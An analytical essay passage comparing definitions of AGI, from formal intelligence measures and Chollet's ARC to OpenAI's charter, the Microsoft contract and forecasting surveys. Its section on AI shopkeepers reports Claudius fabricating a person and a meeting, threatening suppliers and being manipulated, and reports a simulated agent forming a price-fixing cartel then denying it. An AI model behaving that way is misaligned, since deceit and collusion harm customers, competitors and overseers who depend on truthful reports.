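In this formula, whether the agent has to persist depends on the utility function. Orseau and Ring list several questions that can now be asked formally, including which part of the computation is the agent, where its boundary lies and what it means for it to die. They don't answer these questions, but stating them formally is an improvement on leaving them as hidden assumptions. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, by Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses the related problem of how an agent can infer the nature of a universe that contains and computes it.

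Orseau and Ring also observe that, once the environment contains the agent's code, for every agent there is a hostile environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. An agent's reward can therefore depend on acceptance by others, which no amount of ability can guarantee.

### Chollet's efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by success at tasks. He gave the example of OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Enough practice can produce skill at almost any single game, so Chollet thought a measure of intelligence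 should account for how much practice and built-in knowledge a system needs to learn a skill.

He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across some range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E)].

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough and ω is the value we place on reaching it. The inner sum covers each course of training C that would get the system to that level, multiplied by its probability. GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of a good solution that the system cannot get from its starting state and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. P is the share of the solution that the system had at the start, and E is the relevant new information it received in training. Suppose two systems learn the same task, with GD at 0.6 and P at 0.1 for both,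 and both are certain to succeed. If E is 0.2 for one and 0.5 for the other, their ratios GD / (P + E) are 2 and 1, so the system that needed less new information counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

With his concept of generalization difficulty, Chollet differs from Legg and Hutter on the value of simplicity. He imagines a learner that sees two points on a line: −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true and negative numbers are false. If the next point is −0.1 and is also labeled "true", that rule fails, but a longer program that stores both points and assigns the label of the nearer one gets it right. The simplest program that fits the data seen so far can therefore leave out information the learner will need later.

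Chollet also rejected their attempt to do without a human standard. Human intelligence, he argued, is as specialized as the human body, which can swim the English Channel but would not survive on Venus. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods at finding the longest route. Since no mind is good at everything, he concluded that a test has to start from a particular range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range we can study properly at present.

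Learning speed depends on what the learner already knows, so a fair comparison between humans and machines requires a list of the knowledge humans are born with. Chollet took his list from a theory in developmental psychology that divides this core knowledge into four systems. Infants expect objects to hold together and to keep existing when hidden. They expect some objects to be agents that pursue goals efficiently and may respond to one another. They can compare and add small numbers, and they have a basic sense of distance, direction and whether one thing is inside another.

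The list leaves out knowledge of social partners. Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, the psychologists who set out the four systems in 2007, suggested that there may be a fifth, which infants use to pick out the people they might learn from and belong with. A few paragraphs before the list, Chollet mentions social intuition, such as theory of mind, as an example of innate human knowledge, but he does not include it among the four. He says that psychologists have not settled exactly what is innate and that tests should change as they learn more. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) accepts the four as a reasonable limit on the tasks that AI researchers might care about.

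This list covers what a system may bring to the test, but it also limits which tasks the test can include, because Chollet proposed that a fair test should contain only tasks that rely on the four systems and not on learned knowledge, including language. A fair test would therefore have to leave out any task that relied on an infant's sense of whom to trust. His formula has no such restriction. Someone who chose negotiation as the range of tasks and gave it a high value could use the same formula to measure how efficiently a system learns to negotiate.

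Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), contains 1,000 puzzles made of colored grids. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees about three examples of an input grid turning into an output grid, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Some of the grids look like the beginning and end of a purposeful action, but Chollet says a solver may not strictly need to know about goals. Success on ARC therefore implies very little social competence. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, uses puzzle games.

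Chollet's formula treats persistent identity much as Legg and Hutter's does. For simplicity, he assumes that the system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, though he adds that one could extend the approach to lifelong learning. A system that kept no memory between tasks could therefore still get an excellent score.

Chollet's treatment of individuality is more unusual, because he separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. A method for training neural networks on games can be intelligent, in his sense, while the network that plays the game has skill but no intelligence. The learning system takes no part in the final evaluation. Chollet warns that this separation is meant for measuring skill at one moment and does not describe how a child takes a test. But if a company trains a model and then sells access to a fixed copy, the intelligent system might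 be the company's training process, and the customer would be talking to its output.

Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet's formula would give a diplomat little credit for skills that took her 40 years to learn, although her government would be unwise to replace her during a crisis with a quick learner who was new to the job.

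### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Chollet thought that humans are specialized but that researchers should still measure machines against them. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, take a common definition of AGI, an AI that can do everything a human can do, and also question whether humans are general. They argue that AGI is a flawed goal even in its most coherent form, and that AI should instead specialize and aim to be better than humans at what it specializes in.

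They call their alternative Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. It can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability. As in Chollet's definition, the system must be able to learn a skill but need not already have it.

The definition still uses human performance as the level to beat. It also leaves readers to argue over what counts as "important", much as they would argue over what belongs on a list of capacities. How much social competence the definition requires depends on their answer. If comforting the bereaved is important, the system must be able to learn to do it better than people do, but if only science and engineering are, it might never have to speak to anyone.

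The definition implies even less about individuality. It refers to an intelligence without saying whether one system must have all of it, although a goal of specialization suggests many systems, each excellent at something. Separate specialists are enough for some purposes, such as a hospital's surgery and accounting, but a patient with three illnesses usually wants someone who knows about all of them.

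Hassabis had already objected to this line of thought in December 2025, after LeCun said publicly that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In a post on X, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but argued that human brains are extremely general because their architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. As evidence, he pointed out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and modern science.

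Hassabis's argument is a good reply to the claim that humans are not general at all. It works less well against the advice to specialize, because Chollet's map example concerns how efficiently people solve a problem, and an engineer deciding what to build has to care about efficiency. Hassabis also assumes that the learner lasts long enough to finish learning. A person who needed 300 years to master a subject could do it in principle, but she would have to live that long and still remember in the third century what she learned in the first.

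## OpenAI's definition by economically valuable work

Another way to avoid listing capacities is to define AGI by the work it can do. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, memory, stable character and social skill count only as far as the work requires them.

In the charter, OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To estimate that chance, OpenAI would have to know what counts as AGI.

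Willison found that the charter's wording had not changed since at least March 2019, but OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which could include a highly intelligent system that no employer would keep using. In April 2026, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeated the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but did not define AGI.

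### What the wording requires

"Highly autonomous" presumably means that a system needs little supervision. This part of the definition comes closest to requiring an agent that persists over time, since a system that manages a building site alone for a year has to remember which suppliers it has paid. But the charter doesn't specify how long a system must work unsupervised, and one that needs no help for an afternoon is also autonomous, though less so.

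The phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans or what counts as better. A system might outperform the average bookkeeper but not a good one. A machine that drafts slightly worse contracts for a hundredth of the price outperforms a lawyer on cost but not on quality. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in large surveys of AI researchers, avoids this second question by requiring machines to be both better and cheaper.

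Whether a system outperforms humans at "most" economically valuable work depends on how work is measured. Imagine an economy of 60 care workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 lawyers who earn $100,000 each. The lawyers are 40% of the workers but receive 69% of the wages. A system that outperformed every lawyer but could not do the care workers' jobs would meet the definition if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers.

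"Economically valuable" presumably refers to work that people pay for, which would exclude raising one's own children, even though that takes more social skill than many jobs do. What counts as "most" of this work also changes with prices. Once software translates contracts cheaply, translation makes up a smaller share of what people pay for, and the work that machines do badly makes up a larger share. If the definition uses current prices, a system could keep improving at translation without getting any closer to outperforming humans at "most" economically valuable work.

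The charter refers to "systems", so a thousand specialists, each better than people at one job, might together count as AGI. The plural may be incidental, but the definition doesn't require one agent to do all the work. It implies that AGI must be an individual only if some job requires one.

### How much paid work needs social skill

Social skills became more important in the American job market in the decades before the charter. The economist David Deming (2017) found in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* that the share of the American workforce in highly social jobs rose by almost 12 percentage points between 1980 and 2012. The share in jobs that involved a lot of mathematics but less contact with people fell by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that required both mathematical and social skills. Deming also found that social skills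 paid off much more in the 2000s than in the mid-1980s and 1990s.

These figures describe changes, so they don't show whether more than half of all work needs social skill. They also stop in 2012. But they make it harder to believe that a system without social competence could do most valuable work, particularly if "most" refers to wages. NBER's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2015), a summary of an earlier version of Deming's paper, describes jobs that involve much analysis but little social contact as comparatively easy to automate. If that is right, and automated work gets cheaper, the remaining valuable work will become more social, and meeting the charter's definition will require more social competence even if its wording stays the same.

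Deming explains the trend with a model in which workers "trade tasks", each doing what they are relatively best at, and social skills make the trades easier to coordinate. For example, a statistician who writes badly and a writer who cannot do statistics both gain from working together if they get along. A machine that does both tasks well does not need to trade. Some of the social skill in today's jobs may therefore exist because people specialize, and a machine could produce the same output without it. However many specialties it combines, though, a machine would still need social skills for work in which the other person is the customer, such as persuading a frightened patient to take her medicine.

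### What tests of paid work leave out

Nobody can test a system on the whole economy, so researchers choose samples of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, compares AI systems with professionals on valuable tasks. This comes close to the charter's standard, though the paper presents the test as a way to study AI's economic effects, not as a test of AGI.

The team began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of U.S. GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They had the language model GPT-4o classify every task listed for an occupation in a Labor Department database, and kept occupations in which digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with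 an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

Patwardhan and colleagues exclude several kinds of work, including manual work, tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge and "communication between individuals", which would include a nurse talking to a patient. An experienced nurse who took part still praised the tasks for capturing the complexity of the role, including careful attention to clinical accuracy and professional formatting.

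Each task is also self-contained. The system receives a full description and the necessary files and delivers its work once, with no further contact from the client, so it needs no memory of earlier jobs. In a side experiment, the team cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. An office worker missing the same details would normally ask someone, and knowing whom to ask and how often is part of social competence.

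In another experiment, the team had GPT-5 produce four versions of a deliverable and used a second copy of GPT-5 to choose the best. This procedure credits one system with the combined work of five runs. That is reasonable for testing output, since a client who wants a good report may not care how many drafts or agents it took, but it is unhelpful for learning what a single agent can do.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, chose freelance projects instead. They started with the 64 categories of work on the freelancing platform Upwork and removed those they could not test in a standard way, such as local photography. They bought projects from freelancers, each with its brief, input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation and game development, and the average project took a person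 28.9 hours. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that requires interacting with a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They warn that a system with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded work.

In October 2025, the best system on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that experts rated as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The best system on the Remote Labor Index, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the freelance projects acceptably and would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. GPT-5, which was tested on both, had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects. These scores are a year old and are a poor guide to the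 best systems of late 2026, but the gap between them shows how much "outperform humans at economically valuable work" depends on which work a test samples. The freelance projects are longer and include much more design, sound and video. Social contact cannot explain the gap, since both tests leave it out.

It is reasonable to leave out live contact, because a real client reacts differently each time and two systems would not face the same test. But reading either score as progress toward the charter's definition would narrow that definition from most valuable work to work that is both received and delivered as files. The only social competence it would still imply is enough general knowledge of people to understand a brief and guess what a reasonable client would accept.

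### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment with real customers. *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The AI agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. It could search the web and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and secretly posed as wholesalers. It also kept notes, because the shop's full business records were too long for the model to process at once.

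The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*. Some of the losses came from ordinary business mistakes. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it promised only to keep the request in mind.

Claudius also lost money when customers talked it into giving them discount codes, which they used to reduce prices it had already quoted, and some free items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. Claudius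 could understand the argument against discounts, so the failure was at least partly one of propensity. It did refuse requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded a meeting with them that never took place, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human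 as an April Fool's joke, and went back to selling snacks.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused this, and a single episode in one shop is weak evidence about AI agents in general. Under the charter's definition, the episode would count against Claudius only if it made the shop worse, for example by driving customers away or leaving someone waiting for an in-person delivery. The definition therefore implicitly requires a stable identity only to the extent that instability costs money.

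Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, in which the company used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius received software for tracking customers and could always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic counted this requirement among the most useful changes and compared it to the institutional memory that procedures give a human workplace. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

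Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic pointed out that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. A human manager's approval is useful partly because the manager is a different person from the employee. Cash's approval was a much less independent check than you would expect from the two agents' separate jobs.

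The agents were also still easy to fool. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius that everyone in his part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague called Mihir. Claudius announced that Mihir himself had won election as chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to remove him.

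Anthropic's staff were unusual customers, since many of them were trying to make the system fail. The Wall Street Journal's reporters, who tested both versions in late 2025, were just as hard on it. One of them describes the result in Hebrew in Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*. The older version kept to its rules while only a few people could message it. Then the newspaper let in almost 70 journalists. Over more than 140 messages, one of them convinced Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow University, and it began giving away its stock. In this case the identity failure did cost money, because the customer caused it in order to get free snacks. The machine lost more than $1,000 in all.

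Later models have done better, at least in simulation. In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported on Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which models run a simulated vending business with unreliable suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs. In a version with competing AI agents, it organized a price-fixing cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later in simulated time, denied having done so. Persuading rivals to cooperate takes social skill. Someone who judged the system by economic output alone would count the profits as better performance and rank it above a shopkeeper who obeyed the law. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, said that recent models have a much better grasp of their own situation than earlier ones,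 which often did not realize they were AI.

### AGI in the contract with Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a more precise definition of AGI than the charter's because money depended on when it arrived. Willison traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The $100 billion threshold, which The Information reported in 2024, came from the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive.

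According to that report, the test was whether OpenAI's systems were capable of generating this profit. An accountant can add up past profits, but judging what the systems could earn requires a forecast. A single very successful product, such as a program that only placed advertisements, might also meet the threshold without being general. Unlike the charter's definition, a profit test requires customers to accept the product, although they may trust the company and its sales staff more than the machine.

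Under the October 2025 agreement, the expert panel's verdict affected Microsoft's intellectual property rights as well as the revenue payments. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property only until AGI, and rights to its confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 either way. The announcement did not say what standard the panel would apply. If it had specified the charter's definition, the panel would have had to decide which humans a system must outperform and how to count "most" work.

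In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it remained the same. They changed the terms again in April. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share, but now only up to a fixed total. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or the research methods, so Willison's conclusion that the AGI clause is dead is well supported for the payments but less certain for the research rights. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but by then the payments no longer depended on whether it had.

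## The definitions used in AI forecasts

Forecasters need a definition of AGI. Surveys of AI researchers, a forecasting website and a standing panel of experts have all produced dates for something like AGI. The most recent dates range from 2028 to 2098, but they are for different events.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to consider only whether machines could do the work,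 not whether anyone would use them for it.

The jury instruction excludes being accepted as a juror, but not the rest of a juror's work. A juror has to follow the testimony, judge whether witnesses are lying and argue with the other jurors, and under this definition machines must do all of that better than people. HLMI therefore implies a great deal of social competence, although its definition doesn't mention any social skills.

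It is less clear how far the exclusion extends, so each respondent had to decide. For example, many patients would rather hear bad news from a human doctor. If their preference makes being human an advantage in itself, then machines don't need to be good at breaking bad news to meet the definition. A respondent could exclude much of teaching and sales for the same reason.

A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), instead excluded whole tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury. It also set a lower standard, requiring machines to be "collectively" able to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The word "collectively" means that a different machine could do each task. AI Impacts' plural "machines" suggests the same, but less explicitly.

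AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions about juries and feasibility were the same. An occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks, so one would expect the two forecast dates to be close.

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. The 10% dates were 2027 and 2037. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new 50% dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, still 56 years apart. The first survey, in 2016, also showed a gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*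 (2017) reported that HLMI was forecast to be 45 years away and full automation 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, similarly suggests that respondents expected people to keep machines out of at least one job.

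The length of the work could also matter. "Task" may suggest something that takes an afternoon, such as preparing a tax return, whereas an occupation lasts for years. Someone who imagines a headteacher's whole career is more likely to notice that the machine would have to remember the pupils and keep the staff's trust. If so, part of the gap arises because the occupation question more clearly implies a need for persistent identity and social competence.

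This is a guess, and the answers about which occupations would be automated last give it little support. Respondents most often named jobs in the "computer and mathematical" category (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). The top category seems to be the one closest to their own work as AI researchers. If they had been thinking mainly of lasting relationships, they would presumably have named healthcare and management more often.

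### One unified system

Anyone can forecast events on the website Metaculus and revise their forecasts until the site declares the outcome. Metaculus has one question about the first "weakly general AI" and another about the first "general AI system". Both questions require the AI to be a "single unified software system", a phrase that appears in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the second question.

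This condition requires a single system to meet all the criteria. A chess program, a translator and a robot controller that each met one criterion would not together satisfy the definition. The 2012 roadmap's "big switch statement" presumably would not satisfy it either. The HLMI definition has no such condition.

The condition concerns only whether a system is unified, not whether two running copies of it are one agent or two. It may also be hard to apply, because a language model often sends arithmetic to a calculator and questions about the news to a search engine. An accountant who uses a calculator is still one accountant. But if a model handed every hard problem to a specialist program and only passed on the answers, a judge might reasonably say that the model and the programs were separate systems.

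For weakly general AI, the criteria are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. They include:

- passing a Turing test of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner competition, a contest for conversational programs
- scoring at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reaching the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages.

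The system's training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A large part of the internet probably includes more than that, so a model trained on it could fail to qualify even if it is very good at mathematics.

The criteria for the first general AI system are harder, and only some humans need to be able to meet them. They include robotics, competence at answering questions from many fields, and a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test. Participants in the test can exchange text, images and audio files, and the judges are instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions.

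Passing a two-hour test of this kind requires social skill. The system has to follow a joke, notice when the judge is getting suspicious and answer questions about its childhood as a person would. It also has to remember at the end the personal details it gave at the beginning. To pass, it therefore needs theory of mind and a memory and character that last for two hours, though neither has to last until the next day.

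The conversation also leaves out much of what people use social skill for, such as reaching an agreement or finishing a piece of work together, because the judge is trying to expose the system as a machine. And the test partly measures a propensity, because the system has to pretend to be human. A system that always admitted to being a machine would fail, even if people enjoyed talking to it.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the definition of the general system as both too strict and too loose. Because the definition requires robotics, it may not be met until after AI can do remote jobs or help with scientific research. But it doesn't require "long-horizon agency", the ability to pursue a goal over a long period, so a model could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. If that is right, leaving out lasting memory matters, because people who see the forecast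 date will infer that AI can take over jobs that it can't.

On July 26, 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed community estimates of August 2028 for weakly general AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general AI system (about 1,900). The second estimate had hardly changed since March, when Longterm Wiki's copy of it showed September 2032.

### A panel that votes on AGI

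The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. First, in every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if AI helps people get better at their jobs.

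The word "every" makes this definition demanding about social competence. Mediators, therapists and sales managers all have primarily non-physical occupations, and the system has to do better than about nine in ten of them. The definition also refers to "a commercially available AI system" in the singular, whereas OpenAI's charter refers to "systems", so the same system apparently has to do the work of both a mediator and a tax accountant.

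However, the system can fail at up to 10% of the tasks in each occupation. If a therapist's work consists of 20 tasks, the system can fail at two. It could write excellent notes and treatment plans and handle the insurance forms, but fail to win the patient's trust, which is one task out of 20 but affects most of the others. The social competence required by the definition therefore depends on how someone divides the work into tasks.

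A footnote in the same report gives a different definition, a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In a profession with 100,000 members, about 10,000 are above the 90th percentile, but only one is the best. The panelists seem more likely to have answered using the fuller wording in the main text, though the footnote makes this less certain.

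The panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. Each panelist therefore had to predict the judgment of colleagues as well as the progress of AI. That judgment could depend on a capacity that the definition leaves out. For example, if most panelists felt that a system with no memory of yesterday was not really an AGI, they might vote no even if it met both conditions.

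The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so 2050 is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5% (50/80), which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the even-odds date at around 2057. This is an approximation, since it combines medians from separate questions and assumes that the probability rises steadily between the two years.

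### How one system would fare under each definition

A hypothetical system drafts contracts, prepares accounts and writes software better than almost any professional, and costs very little to run. It negotiates poorly, giving way whenever the other side sounds annoyed. It can keep track of a long conversation but remembers nothing from one day to the next, and it has no body.

This system would not amount to HLMI, because it could not negotiate a lease well or fix the building's lift. Negotiating a lease counts because being human is not what makes someone good at it. But other machines could fill these gaps, since the definition covers machines in general. With good robots and a separate program that negotiated very well, HLMI might have arrived even if the original system had not improved. The system's forgetfulness would matter only if some task lasted longer than a day and no other machine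 could do it.

The same is true of full automation, except that the forgetfulness is harder to overlook. A probation officer who forgot every offender overnight could not do the job, however well she handled each meeting. By contrast, the robots might meet the 2019 survey's definition without the negotiating program. Machines could negotiate badly and be forgetful and still meet it, as long as the tasks they could not do, for these or any other reasons, made up less than 10% of the total.

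The system would probably count as weakly general AI on Metaculus, unless its training data included too many SAT exams. It might also pass the harder conversation test. Bad haggling wouldn't reveal it as a machine, because many humans haggle badly too. It would fail to qualify as the first general AI system only because it has no body. If engineers connected it to a capable robot and the combination counted as a unified system, the question could resolve as yes even though the system still wouldn't recognize anyone it had met the day before.

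Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a system that negotiates poorly might pass as an accountant. If two of an accountant's 20 tasks involved negotiation, the system could fail both and still be within the 10% allowance. But it would fail as a sports agent, since negotiation is most of the job, and failing in one such occupation is enough to disqualify it. A careful panelist would therefore vote no, though one who had mostly seen the system's contracts and software might vote yes.

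### Why the dates differ

Two forecasts can differ because of their wording, because different people answered, or because the same people changed their minds. The AI Impacts surveys are good evidence about wording because, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, respondents receive different versions of the questions at random. The people asked about occupations were therefore not systematically more skeptical than those asked about tasks, and the 56-year gap must come almost entirely from the questionnaire. But the surrounding questions and instructions also differed, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

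The format of the answer has a large effect on the forecast, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, half of the respondents received fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and estimated the number of years. The other half received fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and estimated the probabilities. Respondents who estimated years put HLMI 17 years away, while those who estimated probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 weights both formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

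The analysis also affects the forecast. To get a single date from thousands of answers, analysts have to fit a probability curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment.

Other comparisons show how much forecasts depend on who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

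Portfolio says the latest survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts draws its respondents. If other companies' researchers are as optimistic as Anthropic's staff, a fuller sample would have given an HLMI date earlier than 2042. That date might not have been more accurate, since people who work at an AI company know more about its systems but also have reasons to believe in them.

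80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus's forecasters are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters answered a survey that used Metaculus's definition of the first general AI system. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of such a system by 2048, a much later timeline than Metaculus's current estimate. But they answered before ChatGPT came out, so the difference may partly reflect the survey's timing rather than who took it.

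Changes in views of progress are easier to see when the wording of the question stays the same. AI Impacts has asked about HLMI in nearly identical words in each survey. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Most of the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 therefore seems to reflect a change of view in the year after ChatGPT appeared. FutureSearch applies the same approach to individuals, tracking researchers who have published two or more forecasts using similar definitions of AGI.

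Differences between organizations' dates are much harder to explain. Metaculus's 2032 is 18 years earlier than the expert panel's 2050. Metaculus's definition requires a robot, which should push its date later, but it also requires far less professional and social skill, which should pull it earlier. The forecasters are also different people, and the panel's date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Nobody can say how much each of these factors contributes to the 18-year gap.

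The researchers' date for HLMI is 2042 and the panel's date for AGI is 2050, although HLMI looks like the harder target. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and machines must do them more cheaply than people. The panel's AGI needs only 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost, though HLMI doesn't require machines to beat the top tenth of professionals. The panel gave the later date even though it answered more than a year after the researchers, when AI had progressed a lot further. The difference probably comes from the respondents, the requirement that the panel agree or the HLMI question's assumption that science continues undisrupted, rather than from how much ability each definition requires.

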